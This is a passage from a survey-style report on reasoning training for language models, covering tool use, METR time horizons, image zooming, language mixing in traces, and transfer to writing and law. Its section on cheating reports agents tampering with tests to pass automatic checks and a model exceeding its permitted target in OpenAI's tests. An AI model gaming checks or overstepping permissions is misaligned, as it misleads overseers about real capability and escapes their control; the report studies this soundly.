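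It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the tool, because the model with code also had more reinforcement learning. The limit of 16,384 tokens per response probably lowered the text model's score as well. The Qwen team reported 74.4% on AIME 2024 for a distilled model of this size, 11 points above the text score here. A higher limit might narrow the gap, although using fewer tokens is itself an advantage of tools.

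To see whether code helped only with calculation, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how fully a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Even on the least algorithmic problems, the model with code led by about 9 points at 256 attempts. They take this as evidence that the interpreter also helps with abstract problems, for instance by letting the model test a conjecture on examples. But the extra training could also explain the lead, since it might improve reasoning even where code is of little use.

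More frequent use of a tool doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. Lin and Xu tried to get a model to run code earlier by adding a small bonus to the reward. But when every attempt in a group is correct, the bonus is the only difference between the rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies it. About half of the correct attempts then count as worse than average only because they used code later, and training became unstable. Lin and Xu solved this by adding a capped bonus after the division instead. The model then first ran code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and averaged 3.3 rounds of code per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 did not measurably change.

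### When to hand over an exact calculation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how fast a model's accuracy falls as the exact procedure it carries out in text gets longer. In their main test, the model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles needing 10 swaps and 34% of those needing 30. Across twelve models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell to 50% between 19 and 31 swaps.

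The researchers fit these results with an error rate that rises slowly along the trace. For GPT-4o it starts at 2% per step and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each further step, so the chance of completing $d$ steps without an error is at most about

$$e^{-0.02d - 0.0005d^2}$$

This reaches 50% at 22 steps. A user who needs 95% reliability can trust the model for only about two.

On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17–42% on their own and 76–94% with a program that finds the solution. This is the most favourable case for a tool, because the program solves the entire puzzle and the model only has to enter the puzzle and copy the answer. The remaining failures came from mistakes in those two steps. The 19–31 range is more useful as a warning about reliability than as a cutoff below which reasoning in text works better, since the tool was ahead at every length. If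 a dependable program exists and one wrong step ruins the answer, the model should use the program even for fairly short procedures, unless avoiding the call matters more than avoiding an occasional error.

The paper also argues that the limit comes from the attention mechanism, which a model uses to refer back to earlier text, and that training can't remove this limit. The main evidence is that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. An experiment with a small model and a small dataset can't establish a general limit, and the researchers did not try reinforcement learning.

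### METR's time horizons

Most work that people give to agents involves many tool calls over a long task, with chances to notice and repair mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models do such work by their 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. Like the 80% horizon in AISI's cyber tests, it measures task length by the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

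METR pays skilled contractors to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for the length of a task and $h$ for the horizon, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the model's 80% horizon is about 18% of its 50% horizon.

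| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the table METR (2026) published in January, which used an enlarged set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. Before the set was enlarged, METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. These differences are small compared with the twelvefold rise in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they make the ranking of models with similar horizons unreliable.

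In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that any time-horizon measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. An employee who knows a project would usually finish comparable work faster than METR's contractors, who start without that background. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different starting points.

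Reasoning training is only one possible cause of this growth. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, more than five years before o1. Growth has been faster since 2024, which fits the arrival of reasoning models, but developers also improved pretraining and trained models on agent tasks over the same period. The harness also changed. METR chooses one for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual harness for o1 and o1-preview.

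In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Small gains in reliability have a large effect on long tasks. If an agent can't recover from errors, raising its success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing, from 69 to 138. So reinforcement learning could lengthen the horizon a lot by making existing skills more reliable, without teaching any new ones.

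### Cheating on long tasks

An agent with tools can also pass an automatic test without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, who can change the score. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a time horizon of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

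The range is so wide partly because the logistic curve has to extend far beyond METR's original tasks, which took people at most about 16 hours. With $\beta = 0.8$, a model that completes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 12 hours, and one that completes 90% has a horizon of about 250 hours. Counting cheating as success could therefore move the estimate from days of work to months without any change in what the model can do. But it may be too strict to count cheating as failure, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly.

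Rewards based only on the final outcome can teach a model to cheat, because the training algorithm reinforces a shortcut that passes the check just as it would a real solution. METR's result doesn't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating began that way, but it shows that a model can learn to score higher without getting better at the intended task.

OpenAI tested for a related problem by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own models in one kind of situation, so the result doesn't rule out cheating in other situations.

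### Agents doing AI research

Automatic tests cover only part of the work in AI research. An agent can run its code to see if the code works, but it has no comparable test for whether an experiment answers the research question or whether the evidence supports a paper's claims. Since agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, METR's time horizons may overstate how much research they can do on their own.

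Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that model capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR update, 20 November 2026).

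## Do the gains carry over to images and other languages?

Nearly all the results so far come from text problems, most of them in English. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can also write a long trace before they answer. But if a model misreads a diagram, reasoning carefully from the misreading won't help. With other languages, the problem is that a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on which language the model reasons in or whether the user can read the reasoning.

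### Reasoning about an image and zooming into it

A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of tokens and processes them together with the question. In the simplest kind of visual reasoning, the model then generates only text. It can refer back to the image tokens, but they hold limited detail. If a sign in the background takes up a few blurred pixels, a longer reasoning trace won't make it legible.

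OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, can crop, zoom into and rotate an image while reasoning. The new view becomes part of the trace, so the model can pick up details it first missed. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports 95.7% accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large images. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also warned that the models sometimes zoom needlessly and still make basic perception mistakes.

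OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepEyes is an open attempt to train the same ability. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an already fine-tuned Alibaba model. After each passage of reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a rectangle, and the software returns an enlarged crop of that area. The researchers trained it with GRPO and, as in search training, excluded the inserted material from the update. An answer earned a bonus only if it was correct and the model had zoomed in at least once.

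| Test | Main demand | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | DeepEyes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Finding small details | 71.2 | 90.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Reading very large images | 65.3 | 72.6 |
| POPE | Saying whether an object is present | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics with figures | 45.6 | 47.3 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with figures | 25.6 | 26.6 |

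The gain was 19 points on V* and no more than 2 on the three mathematics tests. This makes sense if the mathematics problems depend more on reasoning than on details too small to see without zooming. The training data also favoured perception, since it included V*'s own training set. The 32-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model scored 87.9% on V* without this training, so zooming is not the only way to get a high score.

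### Do the models use what they zoom in on?

A model that zooms in on part of an image and then answers correctly may not have used the enlarged view. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepEyes and two similar models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, with and without the zoom tool. All three used the tool on more than 94% of questions, but it raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. DeepEyes, for example, did slightly worse on V* with the tool.

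The researchers then replaced each model's first crop with one that either contained the object in question or didn't, and read what the model wrote next.

| Model | Missed an object that was there (%) | Reported an object that wasn't there (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 |

DeepEyes reported that the object was present in almost every crop, whether or not it was there, so its reports were no more informative than random guesses. CodeV tended to report that the object was absent, although its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right area.

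Zhao and colleagues repeated the DeepEyes training to see how this happened. During training, V* accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%. Much of the apparent benefit of zooming therefore came from the model getting better at answering from the whole image. The researchers blame training questions that the model can answer without zooming, because it earns the reward on those even if it ignores the crop. DeepEyes's bonus for zooming before a correct answer probably made this worse, since it also rewarded useless zooms.

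FaithTwI is a model trained only on questions where the correct crop raises the current model's accuracy by some minimum amount. As the model improves, questions that no longer need zooming drop out. FaithTwI correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, and it scored 90.1% on V*, compared with 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same study. However, the training data also included images with the object hidden, where the correct response was that the question couldn't be answered. Those examples teach a model to report when it can't detect something, so the choice of questions may only partly explain these results.

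The model that scored 78.5% is also the starting model for DeepEyes, but it scored 71.2% in the DeepEyes paper. If the starting score is 78.5%, DeepEyes's gain on V* is under 12 points rather than 19.

### Mazes that the base model never solved

Visual tasks also give new evidence on whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025; peer-reviewed version at ACL, July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of mazes and named the result Ariadne. The model must write the moves (up, down, left or right) from a green cell to a red one, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct route exactly.

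The 4,700 training mazes had routes of one to five steps. Because the base model almost never completed the longer routes, the researchers also gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake. They then tested routes of up to ten steps. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated chance that random moves of the right length match the route.

| Steps | Base, pass@1 (%) | Ariadne, pass@1 (%) | Base, pass@1024 (%) | Ariadne, pass@1024 (%) | Random moves, one attempt (%) |
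|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 74.8 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 61.1 | 69 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

On mazes of five or more steps, the base model failed even with 1,024 attempts, while Ariadne solved every five-step maze and some with six or seven steps. Shen and colleagues call this decisive evidence against the view that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. The result does meet this report's definition of capability expansion.

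But the base model's score of zero is strange. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of five moves, so 1,024 random attempts would include the right one about 63% of the time. A model that never finds it must be failing systematically, for example by writing routes of the wrong length or in a form the checker rejects. It also did worse than random moves on two-step mazes. Part of the gain from training may therefore have come from fixing the form of the answer.

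That can't be the whole explanation. Ariadne solved two-step mazes in 61% of attempts, about ten times the rate for random moves, so it had learned to read the maze. On six-step mazes, which it never saw in training, it succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, about 20 times the rate for random moves. With 1,024 attempts, Ariadne found 41% of the six-step routes, while random moves would find 22%. The evidence for a new skill is strong on short mazes and much weaker on the longer ones that Shen and colleagues emphasise.

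Yue and colleagues got the opposite result from the same starting model. On MathVista and MathVision, the starting model overtook the version they had trained on geometry problems once both had enough attempts. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers mathematics well but includes very little about mazes. The toy experiments on word problems fit this explanation. Ariadne's partial credit may also have contributed to the difference.

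Shen and colleagues also tested Ariadne on the maps in MapBench, without further training. The score is the length of the model's route divided by the length of the shortest route, so a perfect score is 1. Across nine kinds of map, the average score improved from 1.74 to 1.44. Fine-tuning on the same mazes brought it only to 1.69. The gain was large on hiking trails (2.29 to 1.47) and very small in cities (1.93 to 1.91). Three other Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters also improved on every kind of map.

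On ReasonMap, which uses public transport maps, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.5% on long questions and from 13.3% to 14.5% on short ones. The fine-tuned model did better on the short questions, at 15.4%. Ariadne wrote about twice as many tokens on the long questions, so working through the route step by step might explain some of the transfer. The results suggest that maze training taught the model something useful for planning routes, but they don't show that it became good at reading maps.

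### Longer traces and weaker perception

Training a vision-language model to reason in text can make it worse at perceiving what an image shows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five perception tests, all the reasoning models made more errors than the originals. Accuracy fell less in models trained with reinforcement learning alone than in models that first went through supervised fine-tuning.

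The researchers looked for a cause in the models' attention and found that the reasoning models gave less weight to the image tokens and more to the words of the instruction. In one example, a model was asked whether the picture contained a grey wall. It answered correctly after reasoning of normal length, but when the researchers lengthened its trace, its attention to the image fell and it answered incorrectly.

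Liu and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning traces in several ways, including setting a token limit, adding the word "Wait", and directly adjusting the model's internal activity. As traces got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. The best length was longer for math problems with figures than for perception tasks, and on both, an empty trace did worse than a moderately long one. The decline resembles inverse scaling in text models but starts much earlier. The perception traces in these experiments were at most about 300 tokens long, whereas a text model may write thousands of tokens before its accuracy falls.

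The attention results fit the idea that a model drifts from the image as it writes, but they don't prove it. Low attention to the image could be a sign of confusion instead of its cause, and changing a model's internal activity to lengthen its traces could damage its perception directly. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared finished models without retraining any, so they can't say which part of training caused the loss. DeepEyes, which came from the same Qwen family, is a partial counterexample because its score on POPE, a test of reporting objects that aren't there, improved by about 2 points.

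Audio models have a similar problem. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* that models answering questions about recordings often did worse when they reasoned first, and worse still as the reasoning got longer. Training that rewarded only the answer and its format had not prevented this. The researchers think flawed reasoning survives such training and its errors add up over a longer trace.

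Their model, CESAR, gets additional rewards for the trace itself:

- Consistency: the trace shares words with the question and with the answer the model gives.
- Structure: it contains phrases typical of comparison, deduction or step-by-step analysis, and terms from acoustics, music or speech.
- Brevity: the reward falls steadily as the trace approaches 256 tokens.

A correct answer still counts five times as much as any other single term in the formula. With these rewards, reasoning raised accuracy instead of lowering it, up to a length that differed between models. Fan and colleagues report that CESAR beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio on MMAU Test-mini, a test of audio understanding.

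So the harm from longer reasoning in audio depends on training and isn't inherent in the task. It is less certain that CESAR reasons better in the sense the researchers intend. Its training rewards overlapping words and set phrases, which a model can produce without a valid argument. An AI judge also preferred CESAR's reasoning traces, but phrases that sound analytical can sway such a judge.

### Why reasoning models mix languages

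R1-Zero could mix English and Chinese in its traces because its base model had learned both languages and its reward didn't penalize switching between them. If traces that mix languages are correct slightly more often than others, GRPO will make mixing more common.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested this account. They gave several models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and counted the responses that switched language at least once, ignoring formulas.

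| Model | Training | Responses with a switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat training | 8.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning training | 77.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning training, later version | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat training | 8.4 |
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the pretrained model | 10.9 |
| R1 | Full recipe, with language reward | 27.1 |

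When the problems were in English, each of these models switched languages in fewer than 1% of responses. They mostly switch from Chinese to English, often for a technical term such as "polynomial long division" or a stock phrase such as "wait a minute". Sometimes a model changes language completely after getting stuck, but it usually still doesn't find the answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the stage that triggers language mixing. The Qwen rows support this better than the DeepSeek rows. R1-Zero mixed languages only slightly more often than the chat model and less often than R1, which is the reverse of what DeepSeek described. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most likely next token, while DeepSeek sampled. Their better evidence comes from checkpoints of a single training run on another open model, Tina-Open-RS1, where mixing increased as training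 went on. Within a group of attempts at the same problem, the mixed responses were more often correct.

To discourage R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. If 900 of the 1,000 words in the trace for a Chinese question are Chinese, the reward is 0.9, which is added to the reward for a correct answer. When all the attempts in a group are correct, they can still earn different language rewards, so GRPO keeps pushing the model towards the target language. DeepSeek reported that this slightly reduced performance, but accepted the drop to make the traces more readable.

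### Does mixing help?

DeepSeek's result suggests that mixing languages may help a model reason, and Li and colleagues tested this directly on QwQ-32B-Preview. They blocked all English words, but not formulas, while the model worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, or 28 problems, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0017$).

The same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems because most similar material in its pretraining was Chinese, but that it still tends to switch to English. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help. Using the classifier to guide the choice of language raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

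The experiment shows that this model depends on being able to switch languages, but not that mixing them is a better way to reason, because the model had learned to solve problems with English available and then had to do without it. Blocking a familiar term such as "Pythagorean identity" could derail a solution even if the model would have done just as well after training in Chinese alone. A fairer test is to train two copies of a model, one with a language reward and one without. In DeepSeek's version of that test, the language reward reduced performance only slightly.

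### Reasoning in the user's language

For speakers of most other languages, the model doesn't reason in their language at all, so users who can't read the trace can't check it. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated problems from AIME and GPQA into ten languages and added MGSM, an existing set of school mathematics problems in the same languages. They asked open reasoning models to think in a specified language and used software to identify the language of the trace.

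The table shows what DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model did on AIME when the question was in the same language as the requested trace.

| Requested language | Traces in that language (%) | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | – |
| Russian | 99.8 | – |
| German | 96.4 | English |
| Chinese | 91.4 | Unclear or mixed |
| Japanese | 8.8 | Chinese |
| French | 3.3 | English |

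The amount of text available in a language can't explain this pattern by itself, since French is among the best-represented languages on the web. The distilled model learned to reason from R1's traces, which are mostly in English and Chinese, and it reverts to those languages.

When the researchers began the model's trace with a sentence in the user's language saying that it would think in that language as requested, the model usually continued in that language, but its accuracy on harder problems fell. The table gives averages over all 11 languages for the distilled model and for Skywork-OR1-32B, which was made by training the distilled model further with RLVR.

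| Model and test | Requested language, normal prompt (%) | Accuracy (%) | Requested language, with opening sentence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, AIME | 46.3 | 25.5 | 97.9 | 17.0 |
| Distilled R1, GPQA | 42.3 | 40.3 | 96.6 | 33.4 |
| Distilled R1, MGSM | 94.0 | 70.2 | 98.8 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, AIME | 32.9 | 44.8 | 95.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, GPQA | 32.8 | 53.6 | 94.7 | 39.8 |
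| Skywork-OR1, MGSM | 83.1 | 75.4 | 98.6 | 71.9 |

Prompting the distilled model to write readable traces reduced its number of correct answers on AIME by a third but did not reduce it on school mathematics. Translation errors can't explain the drop, because the questions were the same under both prompts. The model did best when it reasoned in English or Chinese. Reasoning in English gave higher accuracy even when the question was in another language.

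Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made it much more likely to reason in the right language, but its accuracy still suffered.

The two models in the table also give some evidence on whether reasoning training widens the gap between languages. Further RLVR raised AIME accuracy by 19 points under the normal prompt, where the model often reasoned in English or Chinese, and by 13 points when it had to use the requested language. The gains therefore carried over, but the accuracy lost by using the requested language grew from 8.5 points to 15.2. This loss also grew on GPQA and MGSM, and in two of three comparisons between the 7-billion-parameter versions. RLVR also made the models less likely to use the requested language without the opening sentence.

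A model that reasons in English may still be getting better for people who ask in Swahili or Telugu and only need the answer, but the evidence points to a widening gap for those who need to follow the reasoning. That evidence comes from open models of early 2025 and from averages that include English and Chinese, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for any one less-resourced language or whether the models of 2026 have narrowed it.

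## Does reasoning training help where answers cannot be checked?

A program can't check a short story or a legal opinion, so RLVR in its basic form can't train a model to write one. What a model learns from reasoning training on mathematics and code might still carry over to such work and improve it. Developers can also run reinforcement learning directly on writing or advice, using a grader instead of an answer key. Direct training has produced the larger measured gains so far, but most of the scores came from language models.

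### Transfer from mathematics

Before o1, step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, each testing a model prompted to reason against the same model prompted to answer at once. Reasoning added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. Those models reasoned only because the prompt told them to, so training models to reason might have changed the pattern.

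Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models after reasoning training. They measured transfer by dividing each model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{Transferability Index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean relative gain on other tests}}{\text{mean relative gain in mathematics}}$$

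A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage, the index was negative for all nine models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. It was positive for five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning; the exception was DAPO-32B, at −6.8. The comparison isn't quite fair, because all six reinforcement-learned models started from pretrained models, while most of the fine-tuned ones started from chat models, which had more general skill to lose.

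Huan and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct traces from a larger Qwen model, and the other learned through GRPO from the final answers alone.

| Test | Before (%) | Fine-tuned on traces (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
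| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of 29.3 on the last four tests, but the index would be about 5 without CoQA, where the starting score was only 10%. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, where the task is to tell whether a statement is invented. Random guessing should score far higher, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics does little harm to performance on other tasks than evidence that it makes a model better in general.

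One of the paper's examples suggests that fine-tuning does harm by changing more of the base model's behavior. When both models wrote a resignation email, only 14 of the reinforcement-learned model's tokens differed from the base model's ranking, compared with 158 of the fine-tuned model's, which included "Wait" many times. However, all of the tests have known answers, and none covers creative writing or law.

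### Creative writing with thinking on and off

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking models on writing and mathematics. Language models grade WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing task.

| Models compared | WritingBench, without thinking | With thinking | AIME 2025, without thinking (%) | With thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one set of weights | 71.2 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
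| Qwen3-30B-A3B, two versions | 78.2 | 79.1 | 24.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

A gain of less than one point is small even on this scale, where 18 points separate a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from GPT-5. This may be because the models almost never went back to find faults in a draft. In their traces, they mostly planned on writing tasks, whereas on mathematics problems they checked their work and backtracked.

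Human readers found no clear advantage either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written each. They preferred DeepSeek-R1 to the chat model V3 in 42.9% of votes. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60.0% of votes when GPT-5 ran at its automatic setting and 62.9% when it ran at high effort, a difference of four votes out of 140. All three results are compatible with no preference. The comparison of R1 with V3 is the better test of reasoning training because the two share a base model. R1 did win 61.4% of votes against V3 on which story provoked more emotion.

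The researchers also built an automatic judge from several Llama and Qwen models that agreed best with earlier human ratings. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, so anyone relying on it would have reported a decisive win for reasoning.

Thinking can also make a model's ideas less varied, just as RLVR often makes its solutions less varied. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), two models proposed a narrower range of research ideas with thinking on, and their ideas were less like people's than with thinking off.

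### Legal analysis

Results in law depend heavily on the task. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested models on questions that have definite answers and require working through a hierarchy of legal concepts. On the middle task, a thinking version of Qwen3 scored 78.7% and its non-thinking counterpart scored 30.0%. On the hardest task, they scored 34.0% and 0%.

Finding a risky clause in a contract takes less derivation, and thinking made Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters worse at it. *ContractEval* (2025) scored the text they selected against known correct clauses, and thinking lowered their F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly flagged clauses. The paper suggests that thinking models may add irrelevant clauses.

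*BenGER* (2026) comes closest to a lawyer's written work. Models apply German law to the facts of a case, and a language model grades the analysis against a rubric. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 3.5 points higher than the non-thinking version on one set of cases and 4.1 points higher on a separate set of questions. The leading commercial models were about 28 points ahead of it on the first set, so most of that lead must come from something other than a thinking mode.

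The LSAT, the American law school admission test, has separate questions for logical reasoning and reading comprehension. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), thinking raised Claude Opus 4's score on 1,037 questions by 2.5 points overall, with gains of 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension. Thinking seems to help with law when a legal question resembles a derivation. Sprague and colleagues found much the same for prompting.

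### Social and linguistic judgment

Some questions have an answer that most people agree on but that cannot be derived. Many such questions appear in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared nine models on three of these tests. Reasoning models did better than their chat counterparts on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which involves beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep. On that test, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. Changing the effort setting made almost no difference on the other two tests.

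The HiToM result may be partly an artefact of a token limit. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens where they could, and R1's errors on this test cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so some may be answers that the limit cut off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above the 55.8% it reached without thinking. This suggests that moderate reasoning helps with nested beliefs, but it is uncertain whether more reasoning does harm.

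Thinking also changes how models interpret ordinary words. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed, varied how much it thought, and recorded which reading it chose. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking led to significantly more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. The "not all" reading of "some" became 51 points less common with thinking in Qwen3-32B, and 21 points less common at high effort than at minimal effort in GPT-5. Four open models moved the other way, as did DeepSeek-V4.

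With a thinking budget of 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading more often than with no thinking. It became more literal only in longer traces, as if it had first accepted the ordinary meaning and then checked it against strict logic. Training on mathematics could teach that habit, but reinforcement learning isn't needed for it, since the open model MiMo-7B shifted further toward literal readings after supervised fine-tuning alone than after reinforcement learning.

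The literal reading isn't a mistake in itself. Thinking improved other kinds of interpretation, with Qwen3-8B gaining 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 on one set of indirect answers. An indirect answer is one like "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", where the listener has to infer the "no".

Moral questions often have no agreed answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five leading models agreed with one another about as much with thinking mode on as with it off.

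### Rewards from a rubric

To train directly on tasks without an answer key, developers can replace the key with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grading model checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct answer.

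One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The table applies a slightly shortened version of that question's rubric to two invented responses. Response A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Response B recommends 150 mEq and says nothing else.

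| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the severity of the acidosis | 0.3 | No | No |
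| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No |
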